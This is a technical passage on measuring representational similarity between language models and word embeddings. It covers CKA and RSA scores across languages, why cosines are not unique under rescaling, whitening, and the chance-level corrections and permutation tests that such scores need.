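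The average CKA in the last layer was 0.78 for one collection of sentences. Shuffling the sentences so that translations no longer matched lowered it to 0.17. CKA was higher for related languages, such as English and German (0.82), than for distant ones, such as Chinese and Arabic (0.64). It also rose as the amount of training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. English text in the non-English training data is unlikely to explain the similarity, since it made up at most 0.1% of the text for the main non-English models.

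The Goldfish models might agree because they share a design, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups, covering English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. CKA averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling, and every pair of models scored well above its shuffled baseline.

Sentence length, rather than meaning, may explain part of the gap. Long sentences usually have long translations, and shuffling breaks that match too. If the average hidden state varies with sentence length, length alone can make two models' representations look similar. The Goldfish results for single words are less open to this objection. Zhou and colleagues matched words with their translations and averaged each word's hidden states over its pieces. CKA was much lower, at 0.36, but the shuffled score was only 0.03. A word's position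 in its sentence could still contribute to the similarity, since translated words often appear in similar places.

These results are compatible with those of the 7-billion-parameter models, because models can be far more alike than expected by chance and still differ enough that a finding about one doesn't hold for another.

### Word statistics

Language models may share similarity structure because they learn from texts with similar word statistics. The argument is clearest for word2vec, which usually gives each word an input vector and an output vector. For each pair of words that occur near each other, training raises the dot product of the first word's input vector and the second word's output vector. It also draws k random words and lowers the dot products of their output vectors with the first word's input vector.

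Take the words "cat" and "purr", and let x be the dot product of the input vector for "cat" and the output vector for "purr". Let p be the share of "purr" among the words near "cat", and q its share among the random draws. The training objective contains x in proportion to

p log σ(x) + kq log σ(−x)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is largest where its derivative, p(1 − σ(x)) − kqσ(x), is zero. Since σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) = eˣ, the best value is

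x = log(p/q) − log k

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg derived in 2014 that x = log(p/q) − log k. The first term, log(p/q), measures how much more often two words occur together than expected by chance. If "purr" makes up 1 in 100 words near "cat" (p) but only 1 in 10,000 random draws (q), and k is 5, then x = log 100 − log 5 = 3.0.

The best value depends on the text and on k, but not on the random start, so two runs with the same text and k have the same target table of dot products. Their vectors can still be oriented differently, because rotating all input and output vectors together changes none of these products. Neither run matches the table exactly, because a few hundred numbers per word can't reproduce a table with a column for every word in the vocabulary. Rettenmeier attributes the remaining differences between runs to the random start, the order of the text and the random skipping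 of frequent words.

The argument is incomplete because it fixes only the products between input and output vectors, whereas RSA compares input vectors with each other. The similarities between input vectors could in principle differ between runs, but they hardly did for "cat" and "dog".

Language models predict the next token from a whole context, but their last step is similar, because each token's score is also a dot product. For the model to predict well, these scores must match the log probabilities up to a constant shared by all tokens. Training therefore tends to give similar unembeddings to tokens that follow the same contexts. An untied embedding affects the prediction only through the layers above it, which can compensate for differences in the embedding. Word statistics should thus constrain unembeddings more tightly than untied embeddings, as the Llama 3 results suggest. Lee and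 colleagues add that tied embeddings may agree across models only because they are tied.

Two texts can also have the same statistics without sharing a sentence. *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* gives the example of months, which form a circle inside language models. The probability that two months occur together depends only on the time between them, so January and February are as likely to occur together as June and July. The paper proves that this kind of regularity produces the circle in word embedding models.

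The months of the year show why models trained on different text can share similarity structure. Suppose the months are numbered from 1 to 12 and month j is placed at (cos 30j°, sin 30j°). The dot product of months j and k is then cos(30(j − k)°), which depends only on the interval between them. It is 0.87 for neighbouring months and −1 for months half a year apart. If how often two months occur together also depends only on the interval, and falls as the interval grows, no other two-dimensional arrangement fits the variation in a table of their co-occurrence counts better. Embeddings learned from any text with this pattern should therefore form the same circle, possibly rotated or reflected.

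This explanation predicts that models agree more when their texts have similar statistics, whatever their random starts. Results from the older methods support it. Wendlandt and colleagues compared 2,521 words across seven collections of text and three methods. Words tended to keep more of their neighbours when both sets of vectors came from the same collection or the same method. But the factors together explained only 30% of the variation in neighbour scores, perhaps because much of that variation comes from crowded neighbourhoods.

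The evidence is thinner for large language models. The low score for GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo-7B fits the prediction but could have other causes. A better test would be to train one model design with one tokenizer on several texts that overlap by known amounts, then check whether RSA scores between the models rise with the overlap.

### A shared grammar behind different words

Word statistics can also be similar in two languages. For example, "dog" occurs near "bark" in English much as "Hund" occurs near "bellen" in German. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* proposes a deeper reason for agreement across languages. It assumes that sentences have a hidden hierarchy, in which all languages share the abstract levels and each language has its own surface levels.

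The paper tests the idea on artificial languages. Each symbol has four possible rules, each of which replaces it with two other symbols. A sentence starts as one symbol and has 16 tokens after four rounds of replacement. Two languages share the rules at the upper levels but have different symbols and rules at the lower ones. A sentence and its translation come from the same upper levels, completed separately in each language.

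In such a language, the best method for predicting the next token is known exactly. It works upwards from the observed tokens to estimate the hidden symbols, then back down to predict the next token. Both languages share the upper symbols, which the method estimates halfway through the calculation. If transformers learn something like this method, their representations of a sentence and its translation should be most similar in the middle layers.

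One study trained a separate eight-layer transformer on each language and compared the models' average hidden states for 2,048 translated sentences. Agreement between the two models was low near the input, higher in the middle layers and lower again near the output. It peaked in a later layer when no training sentences mixed the languages. Agreement was stronger when the languages shared more levels. A single model trained on both languages showed the same pattern.

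The theory also predicts that agreement should appear only when a model has enough training data to learn the rules the languages share. Transformers learn the rules of these languages from the surface upwards, and with too little data they learn only the rules that differ between languages. In models trained on both languages, agreement emerged and strengthened as the training set grew.

These experiments show that a shared hierarchy is enough to make separately trained models agree. They can't show that English and Polish share one, because the researchers built the hierarchy into the languages they tested. A further prediction concerns real languages. Each layer carries forward much of what earlier layers computed, including details of wording, so removing the part of a hidden state that a linear formula can predict from the previous layer should leave newer, more abstract information.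 That information should be more alike across languages. The researchers confirmed this for most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences with Romanian and Polish translations. Each comparison used the same model for both languages, so the test is better evidence for the account of what the layers do than for the claim that separate models agree.

Zhou and colleagues compared separate models of real languages, and their results partly fit the theory. As predicted, agreement was higher for related languages and rose with the amount of training text. But CKA varied little from layer to layer, with no clear peak in the middle. The choice of score may explain this, since the artificial-language experiments used neighbour-based scores, which can behave very differently from CKA.

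The two explanations make different predictions about word embeddings. The artificial languages have no surface symbols or rules in common, so the theory gives no reason to expect their token embeddings to agree. If word statistics are responsible, the embeddings should already agree. In Zhou and colleagues' English–French comparison, matched scores were higher than shuffled ones at the embedding layer too, for both single words and whole sentences. This suggests that word statistics explain at least part of the agreement, and the shared hierarchy may add to it in later layers.

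## When training does not fix a model's own cosine similarities

RSA relies on each model having one definite pattern of cosines, but in some models the cosines between words can change a great deal without changing the predictions. Training then does not favor one set of cosines over another, so a low RSA score between two models may not reflect any difference in what they learned. This is a more serious problem than rotation, which does not change cosines.

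### Stretching the words and shrinking the contexts

Word2vec's training objective depends only on dot products between its input vectors (the word vectors) and its output vectors (the context vectors). The same is true of GloVe and of latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of word counts. If the context vectors are the rows of a matrix U and the word vectors are the columns of a matrix V, the product UV contains all these dot products, so the loss depends on the vectors only through UV.

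Now let C be any invertible matrix. Replace V by CV and U by UC⁻¹. The product is

(UC⁻¹)(CV) = U(C⁻¹C)V = UV

so the predictions and the loss stay the same. But the dot product of two words a and b becomes aᵀCᵀCb instead of aᵀb, so unless C is a rotation combined with a uniform change of scale, it changes some of the angles in the space.

Take the earlier stretch of the four-word model A, which doubled the second coordinate of every word, and also halve the second coordinate of every context. Suppose the context "fur" is at (2, 1). Its dot product with "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. After the change, "fur" is at (2, 0.5) and "dog" is at (0.8, 1.2), and the dot product is again 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. The cosines between words do change:

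| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| dog, car | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| dog, truck | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| car, truck | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| cat, truck | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| cat, car | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The nearest neighbour of "dog" changes from "cat" to "car", and even "truck" is now slightly closer to "dog" than "cat" is. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 instead of 2 lowers the RSA score between the two versions from 0.87 to 0.49. *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* (Mu, Yang and Zheng, 2018) gives an example in which two perpendicular word vectors become nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.99, while the training objective stays the same.

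### How many solutions there are

Carrington and colleagues calculated how much freedom this leaves. A matrix C with d rows and d columns has d² free entries. Rotations account for d(d − 1)/2 of these degrees of freedom and uniform scaling for one more, and neither affects cosines. The solutions with different cosines therefore form a family of

d² − d(d − 1)/2 − 1 = d(d + 1)/2 − 1

dimensions. In the four-word example, d is 2 and the family has two dimensions: how strongly to stretch the space and in which direction. With 300 numbers per word, a common choice for word2vec and GloVe, it has 45,149.

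To test whether a model's cosine similarities can vary much without changing its training predictions, researchers multiplied published GloVe and word2vec vectors by 1,000 random matrices of each of two kinds. They scored each version by how well its cosine similarities matched human ratings of word similarity. The scores varied widely, although every version would have made the same predictions in training. The researchers also searched for the amount to stretch each coordinate that would give the best score. For word2vec, this raised the rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.700 to 0.797 on one list of word pairs and from 0.441 to 0.583 on another.

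These gains are probably overstated, because the search tuned 300 numbers on the same word pairs used for scoring, and the first list has only 353 pairs. Carrington and colleagues say that practical use of the method would need separate test data. The clearer result comes from the random matrices, which show that a ranking of embedding methods by their cosines may depend partly on which of many equally good solutions each method happened to reach. But the original GloVe vectors scored towards the top of the range for random versions, so training apparently did not reach its solution at random. Random matrices are a weak baseline, though, because some shrink a coordinate almost to zero and so erase information.

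### Items that are similar only to themselves

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Steck and Ekanadham work at Netflix, and Kallus at Netflix and Cornell University. Their models start from a table X, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and learn two matrices A and B. The rows of B are the item vectors and the rows of XA are the user vectors. They compare two common training objectives, where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large numbers:

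1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first objective penalises only the product of A and B, so stretching one matrix and shrinking the other doesn't change its value. The second penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, which makes the cosines unique.

The first objective gives its most extreme result when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items. The best product then has the form ABᵀ = PSPᵀ, where P is an orthogonal matrix and S is diagonal. If we split this product into A = PS and B = P, the rows of B are perpendicular, so every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. Splitting it into A = P and B = PS gives exactly the same recommendations but generally quite different cosines.

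The word vectors of a full vocabulary can't all be made perpendicular, because a 300-dimensional space has room for only 300 perpendicular vectors. But if no word's vector on a 40-word list is a weighted sum of the others, some invertible matrix makes all 40 perpendicular, and other matrices give them almost any pattern of cosines. In a model such as word2vec, the predictions alone therefore put almost no limit on the RSA score for a short list.

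Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and trained models with 50 dimensions. Three ways of rescaling a solution to the first objective gave visibly different patterns of item similarities. The researchers compared the patterns by eye, so the simulation illustrates the problem without measuring it.

### Stretching a trained network

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in two small image classifiers. One recognises handwritten digits, and the other sorts small photographs into ten classes with 68% accuracy. In each network, Cain multiplied the hidden states by an invertible matrix and the final classifier's weights by the matrix's inverse. The predictions didn't change, and the scores behind them differed only by rounding errors.

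The cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average in the digit network and by 0.05 in the photograph network. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The average Jaccard similarity of the two sets was 0.72 in both networks. Two sets of ten with that similarity share about 8.4 neighbours, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, not about 28% as Cain concludes.

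Stronger stretching had a larger effect. When the most stretched direction in the photograph network grew 20 times as much as the least stretched one, 37% of images got a different nearest neighbour. Cain inserted these matrices by hand after training, so the experiment doesn't show that training itself produces such differences. The results also don't transfer directly to language models. Cain points out that transformers' normalisation steps and residual streams may restrict which transformations are possible.

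### Penalties, normalisation and whitening

Separate penalties on the two matrices remove the freedom to stretch a coordinate. In model A, the squares of the words' second coordinates add up to 2. Suppose those of the contexts do too, so the total penalty on this coordinate is 4. Doubling the words' coordinates and halving the contexts' would change it to 8 + 0.5 = 8.5. The predictions would be no better, so the original version would have the lower training loss once the penalty is included. Mu and colleagues prove that, with such penalties, two optimal solutions related by an invertible matrix can differ only by a rotation, provided that the word and context matrices both have full rank, meaning that the vectors use every dimension.

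Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls all weights towards zero during training, acts much like a pair of separate penalties. But unique cosines aren't necessarily meaningful, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether those from their second objective are the best measure of similarity. In *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) remove even the freedom to rotate by fixing as many context vectors in advance as there are dimensions. This makes the solution unique, but the cosines between words then depend on the values chosen for the fixed vectors.

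Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics of Steck and colleagues but blames the training objective, not cosine similarity. Bouhsine proposes keeping every item vector at length 1 throughout training. Normalising the vectors only after training can't change any cosine, because cosine similarity already divides by their lengths. In the stretched example, scaling "dog" from (0.8, 1.2) to length 1 gives (0.55, 0.83), which still points in a different direction from the original (0.8, 0.6).

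Bouhsine argues for normalising during training because stretching would give some item a length other than 1, which the constraint forbids. The proof has a gap, because growth in one coordinate can cancel shrinkage in another. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 moves two perpendicular items from (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5.

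Adding items can rule out such stretches. For example, this stretch would lengthen a third item at (1, 0) to 1.22, so including that item would rule it out. To rule out all stretches along the k coordinate axes, k items are enough if their lists of squared coordinates are linearly independent. Ruling out every invertible matrix C except rotations takes at least k(k + 1)/2 items in sufficiently varied positions, because each item b gives one equation, bᵀ(CᵀC − I)b = 0, and the symmetric matrix CᵀC − I has k(k + 1)/2 free entries.

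With 300 dimensions, this requires 45,150 items, which a large word2vec vocabulary easily exceeds. At a width of 1,024 it requires 524,800, about ten times the vocabulary of GPT-2, so normalising a language model's token vectors would not be enough by itself. Normalising the context side could supply the missing equations, since a large text collection contains far more contexts than a vocabulary has tokens.

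A researcher who only has the finished vectors can use whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors are equally spread out in every direction. For uncentred vectors, the dot products after whitening are the entries of Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹V. Replacing V by CV gives

VᵀCᵀ(CVVᵀCᵀ)⁻¹CV = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹V

so every solution in the family has the same whitened cosines. In the four-word example, whitening the stretched version restores the original cosine of 0.80 between "cat" and "dog".

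Whitening should use the whole vocabulary, because whitening a list of d words in d dimensions makes them all perpendicular if their vectors are linearly independent. Whitening also stretches the directions in which the words hardly vary, and these may be mostly noise. Carrington and colleagues tested a constraint that has the same effect as whitening. On the 353-pair list, it raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.601 to 0.641 for GloVe but lowered it from 0.700 to 0.645 for word2vec. On the other list, it raised the correlation for both models. Whitening makes the cosines well defined, but it doesn't reliably bring them closer to human judgement.

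Some researchers whiten language models' unembeddings for a similar reason. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the covariance of the unembeddings to define an inner product under which independent concepts should be roughly perpendicular. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder found no meaningful features in an unembedding matrix that had not been whitened.

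To avoid choosing coordinates, Steck and colleagues suggest another option, computing cosines between the model's predictions. For word2vec, this means comparing the columns of UV, each of which contains one word's dot products with all contexts. UV is the same for every solution, so these cosines are too. But they depend on which contexts the researcher includes and how much weight each one gets.

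### How much of this carries over to transformers

A transformer has many layers between its token embeddings and its output, so it isn't a single product UV. But its last step has a similar form. Let r be the final hidden state after the division in RMSNorm, G the diagonal matrix of learned gains and U the unembedding matrix. The token scores are

z = UGr

For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal,

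(UD)(D⁻¹G)r = UGr

We can therefore stretch the coordinates of the unembeddings and shrink the final gains by the same factors. In an untied model, no other part of the network uses either, so the outputs stay the same for every text.

Suppose the word vectors of model A are unembeddings, r is (0.6, 0.8) and both gains are 1. "Dog" is at (0.8, 0.6), so its score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. If we double the second coordinate of every unembedding and set the second gain to 0.5, "dog" moves to (0.8, 1.2), the hidden state after the gains becomes (0.6, 0.4), and the score is still 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. But the cosines between the unembeddings change as in the table above. RMSNorm doesn't prevent this, because the gains come after the division.

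This freedom is much smaller than in word2vec because it only allows stretching along the model's own axes. At a width of 4,096, it can change cosines in 4,095 independent ways, compared with about 8.4 million for an unrestricted product. It is also easy to remove by multiplying the gains into the unembedding matrix, which replaces U by UG. Two models that differ only by D have the same UG, so the cosines between its rows are also the same. It is best to do this before comparing the unembeddings of untied models.

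Adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't affect the predictions either. It changes all token scores by the same amount, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. In model A, adding (1, 1) to every word's vector changes the cosine between "cat" and "truck" from −0.60 to 0.63. Centering the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary removes the effect of any such shift.

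Tying the embeddings prevents both changes. A tied model also uses the unembeddings as its input vectors, so stretching or shifting them alters the hidden states from the first layer on. The gains in the transformer blocks can't generally undo a stretch, because RMSNorm divides by a different length and the stretched vector also remains in the residual stream. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that the simple changes an unmodified RMSNorm transformer does allow are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. In a tied model, these changes apply in the same way to both uses of the matrix, and neither affects cosines.

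Untied input embeddings also feed into the residual stream, so the stretching argument doesn't apply to them. Their cosines can still vary, because later layers can compensate for differences between embeddings.

Attention heads, the parts of a block that move information between positions, can also be rescaled without changing the output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes doing this by multiplying a head's queries by a number and dividing its keys by the same number. This doesn't affect cosines within one head, but it can change cosines between vectors that join the queries of several heads. Token embeddings and the hidden states in the residual stream stay the same.

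### Which solution training chooses

Training may reach some solutions more often than others, even when they are equally good. One reason is that gradient descent is biased toward some solutions, even without penalties. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps the difference between the squared sizes of successive layers constant.

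For a loss that depends only on UV, this is easy to check. Let E be the gradient of the loss with respect to UV. Gradient descent changes U at the rate −EVᵀ and V at the rate −UᵀE. The rates of change of UᵀU and VVᵀ are then both

−(UᵀEVᵀ + VEᵀU)

so UᵀU − VVᵀ never changes. If all vectors start close to zero, this difference starts close to zero and stays there. In the stretched version of model A, the squares of the second coordinates add up to 8 for the words and 0.5 for the contexts. A run that started near zero would not arrive at this version. It would reach a balanced solution, like the one that equal penalties select. Real training takes finite steps and often uses Adam, so the result holds only approximately at best.

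Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that networks with two linear layers can compute the same function with almost any similarity matrix in the hidden layer. In one example, the hidden representations form the outline of an elephant. But the networks with the smallest weights all share a single similarity matrix, which depends only on the training data. Networks that are robust to noise in their weights must also have a similarity matrix that reflects the task, whereas robustness to noise in the inputs does not require this. If training favours solutions that survive small disturbances to the weights, this could explain why separate runs agree.

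Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, reach a similar conclusion for stacks of linear layers between fixed matrices. Most of the best solutions in their model have representations that do not match across networks. Yet stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small random batches, tends to reach solutions with small gradients, whose representations are the same up to rotation and scale, even in networks with different widths, depths and input encodings. The proof requires prediction errors to be independent of the input, which is unrealistic for language.

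However, *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) shows that weight decay leads such networks to different representations. This is consistent with the proof by Mu and colleagues. Weight decay can uniquely determine each network's cosines, but in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, those cosines depend partly on how the inputs are encoded. Two networks with different encodings can therefore have different cosines.

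Measurements suggest that training reaches similar solutions. If word2vec's stretch were random, the cosine between "cat" and "dog" would vary widely between runs, but it hardly changed in Rettenmeier's. The unembeddings of the Llama models that Lee and colleagues compared also agree closely. These results are good evidence against random stretching, but weaker evidence that the cosines reflect only the text, because runs with the same optimiser and settings could all produce the same stretch. Models from two developers with different training methods could therefore get a lower RSA score just because their stretches differ.

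### Similar predictions, different representations

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models' representations can differ much more when their predictions nearly match than when they match exactly. The paper studies models that score each label by the dot product of a final hidden state f(x) and an unembedding g(y), as language models do for tokens.

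The analysis starts from a known theorem about exact matches. If two such models have the same width and assign the same probability to every label for every input, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear transformation. Their unembeddings differ by the matching inverse transformation and possibly a shift. The theorem requires diversity, meaning that the hidden states span the whole space and so do the differences between unembeddings. This is plausible for a language model because it has far more tokens than dimensions.

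If two transformers with RMSNorm made identical predictions, a transformation would map one model's final hidden states to the other's. Once the RMSNorm gains are absorbed into the unembeddings, all these hidden states have the same length in both models, so the transformation must preserve that length for every context. With enough contexts in varied positions, only a rotation does so. The two models' centred unembeddings would therefore have exactly the same cosines.

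None of this is guaranteed when the predictions are only nearly identical. Nielsen and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they differ more. They prove that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to 0 even though no linear transformation comes close to matching their hidden states.

Their construction places the labels' unembeddings around the origin, all at the same length, and puts the hidden state for each input nearest to the correct label's unembedding. The second model arranges the same labels in a different order, so "cat" might lie between "dog" and "horse" in one model and between "truck" and "ship" in the other. Lengthening the unembeddings makes both models give almost all the probability to the correct label. They still rank the other labels differently, but those labels have so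 little probability that the difference barely affects the KL divergence between the models. In a simulation, raising the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the models' hidden states, which would be 1 for a perfect linear match, never rose above 0.001.

The proof requires more labels than dimensions, which language models have, and probabilities that can come arbitrarily close to 0. It shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers with only two dimensions in the last layer. In one classifier, the "truck" images lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. Their KL divergence was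 about 1.1, so they performed almost equally well, but their predictions were not nearly identical. In separate tests on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

This problem may affect language models less than classifiers with one correct label per input, because many contexts have several plausible next tokens and a model has to get their relative probabilities right. But most tokens are very unlikely in any given context, and errors in their scores hardly change the KL divergence.

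A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), measures how close two models are by the distance between their token scores, after centering the scores in each context. This gives an unlikely token as much weight as a likely one. Models whose scores are close enough must have hidden states that nearly match after a linear transformation. A small KL divergence guarantees this only if no probability in either model falls below some minimum τ. Even then, the squared distance between the scores can be as large as the KL divergence times 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/128,000 and this factor is at least 70 million, so even a KL divergence of 0.001 guarantees almost nothing about the representations.

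## How chance, model size and sample size distort the scores

Even if two models have well-defined similarities, a score means little until we know what two unrelated models would score. For linear CKA, this chance level can be far above zero. It depends on the models' width and the number of words, so one pair of models can score higher than another without being more alike.

### Why unrelated vectors can have a high CKA

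Take n words and two models of width d, and draw every coordinate of every vector independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The two models then have nothing in common. Ignoring the small effect of centering, we can estimate each part of CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖):

1. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. Each product has an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so the entry has an average square of n. There are d² entries, so ‖YᵀX‖² is about nd².
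2. Each of the d diagonal entries of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, which is about n. Together they contribute about n²d to ‖XᵀX‖². The other entries, roughly d² of them, again have an average square of n and contribute about nd². The total is nd(n + d), and ‖YᵀY‖² is about the same.

The denominator is the product of the two square roots, which is also about nd(n + d). Therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

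For 1,000 words and a width of 768, this is 768/1,768 = 0.43. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation that also covers unequal widths. For equal widths it reduces to d/(n + d + 1), which is practically the same.

| Number of words | Chance level at width 768 | Chance level at width 4,096 |
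|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 128,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The diagonal of each model's table of dot products causes the problem. Its entries are always positive, so the two diagonals agree to some extent however we match the words.

Real word vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. We can calculate it exactly for any two sets of centered vectors by averaging over every way of shuffling one model's words. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products, with diagonals that add up to s and t. Each row of a centered table adds up to 0, so the off-diagonal entries of L add up to −t. Averaged over all shuffles, every diagonal place in L contains t/n and every other place contains −t/(n(n − 1)). Multiplying these by the matching entries of K and adding the products gives st/n + st/(n(n − 1)) = st/(n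 − 1). Dividing by ‖K‖ ‖L‖ gives the average shuffled CKA:

√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the models' effective numbers of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², as in the formula for a single moved word. If both are 100, the chance level for 1,000 words is 0.10, regardless of the models' widths. But wider models often have more effective dimensions.

Width also inflates the score when two models do have something in common. Suppose each coordinate in one random model correlates at 0.5 with the same coordinate in the other. With unlimited words, CKA would be 0.5² = 0.25. With n words and width d, it is about (0.25n + d)/(n + d). For 1,000 words, that is 0.58 at width 768 and 0.85 at width 4,096, although the wider models are no more alike than the narrower ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that for a fixed number of items, CKA in this kind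 of example approaches 1 as the width grows.

Debiased CKA corrects for this by leaving out the diagonal and adjusting the centering, so unrelated vectors score about 0 on average. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA hardly changed. Debiased CKA dropped to zero for the shuffled recordings, while for the correctly matched ones it showed slight alignment with one type of brain scan and none with the other. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) warns that the usual debiased score can be far too low when researchers observe only some of the neurons. This matters less for language models, whose coordinates are all available.

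### Chance levels of the neighbour score and RSA

The mutual nearest-neighbour score has a low chance level that doesn't depend on the width of the models. With n words, each word has n − 1 possible neighbours. If we shuffle one model's words, each of a word's k nearest neighbours in the first model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest neighbours in the second. The average chance score is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,000 words.

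RSA does better still, because its average score over all shuffles is exactly zero. If we keep the first model's list of cosines fixed and shuffle the words in the second model, each of the second model's word pairs lands opposite "cat, dog" equally often over all shuffles. The average cosine opposite "cat, dog" is therefore the average of the second model's whole list, and the same is true for every other pair. The correlation subtracts this average, which leaves an average of zero opposite every pair. Shuffling only reorders the second list, so its spread and the denominator of the correlation stay the same. The average correlation is therefore zero, and the same argument works for rank correlations.

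Gröger and colleagues found that RSA stayed near zero at every width in simulations with unrelated random vectors. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, RSA also avoids the inflation, giving about 0.25 at both widths.

The scores of individual shuffles still scatter around zero, and they can scatter more widely than the number of pairs suggests. If the 780 pairs among 40 words were independent, the standard deviation would be 1/√779 = 0.036, and a score of 0.1 would be clear evidence of agreement. But some words may be close to most other words and others far from most, perhaps because of their frequency. In the extreme case, each word has its own number, and the cosine of two words is the sum of their numbers. The RSA score is then exactly the correlation between the 40 numbers in one model and the 40 in the other. Its standard deviation under shuffling is 1/√39 = 0.16, so a score of 0.1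 could easily arise by chance.

### The permutation test

A permutation test measures this scatter directly:

1. Calculate the score with the words correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the words of one model, so that "dog" in the first model might be matched with "truck" in the second. Reorder the rows and columns of the similarity matrix together. Shuffling the 780 cosines separately would treat them as independent, which is the mistake the test should avoid.
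3. Calculate the score again, and repeat with new shuffles K times in total.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. The p-value is this count plus 1, divided by K + 1.

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, but a very short list can't give a small p-value. The four words "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" have only 24 possible orders. In the earlier example, both the correct order and its reverse give an RSA score of 1, because the four vectors form a symmetrical fan. The p-value for a perfect score is 2/24 = 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

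A small p-value shows only that the words match better than at random. In the earlier example of 20 animals and 20 vehicles, two models had an RSA score of 0.8 just because both separated the two categories. Shuffling all 40 words freely mixes animals with vehicles and produces scores that average zero, so the real score would be highly significant. If we shuffle animals only among animals and vehicles only among vehicles, the shuffled scores stay around 0.8 and the real score is no longer unusual. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles of this kind when the items form groups.

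### The best of many layers

Studies of hidden states often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Chance alone raises that score as the number of pairs grows. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. The highest of 100 independent draws from a Gaussian distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favours deeper models. Deeper models are usually wider too, which raises the chance level for every pair.

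Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together. Their calibration works for any score with a known maximum:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and take the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the items in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Recalculate every pair of layers and again take the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 at least 200 times.
4. Sort the real result and all the shuffled ones from lowest to highest, and find the threshold τ below which about 95% of them lie. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 values.
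5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

A perfect score remains 1, and scores typical of chance become 0. Step 2 has to repeat the whole search over pairs of layers. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair separately and then took the highest calibrated score, that score still rose with the number of layers.

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, we can use the chance levels of 0.434 and 0.804 as approximate thresholds. The calibrated score is then (0.576 − 0.434)/(1 − 0.434) = 0.25 for the narrower pair and (0.853 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.25 for the wider pair. The method is deliberately conservative, so a calibrated score of 0 can mean either that there is no agreement or that the agreement was too weak to detect with that number of items.

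### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

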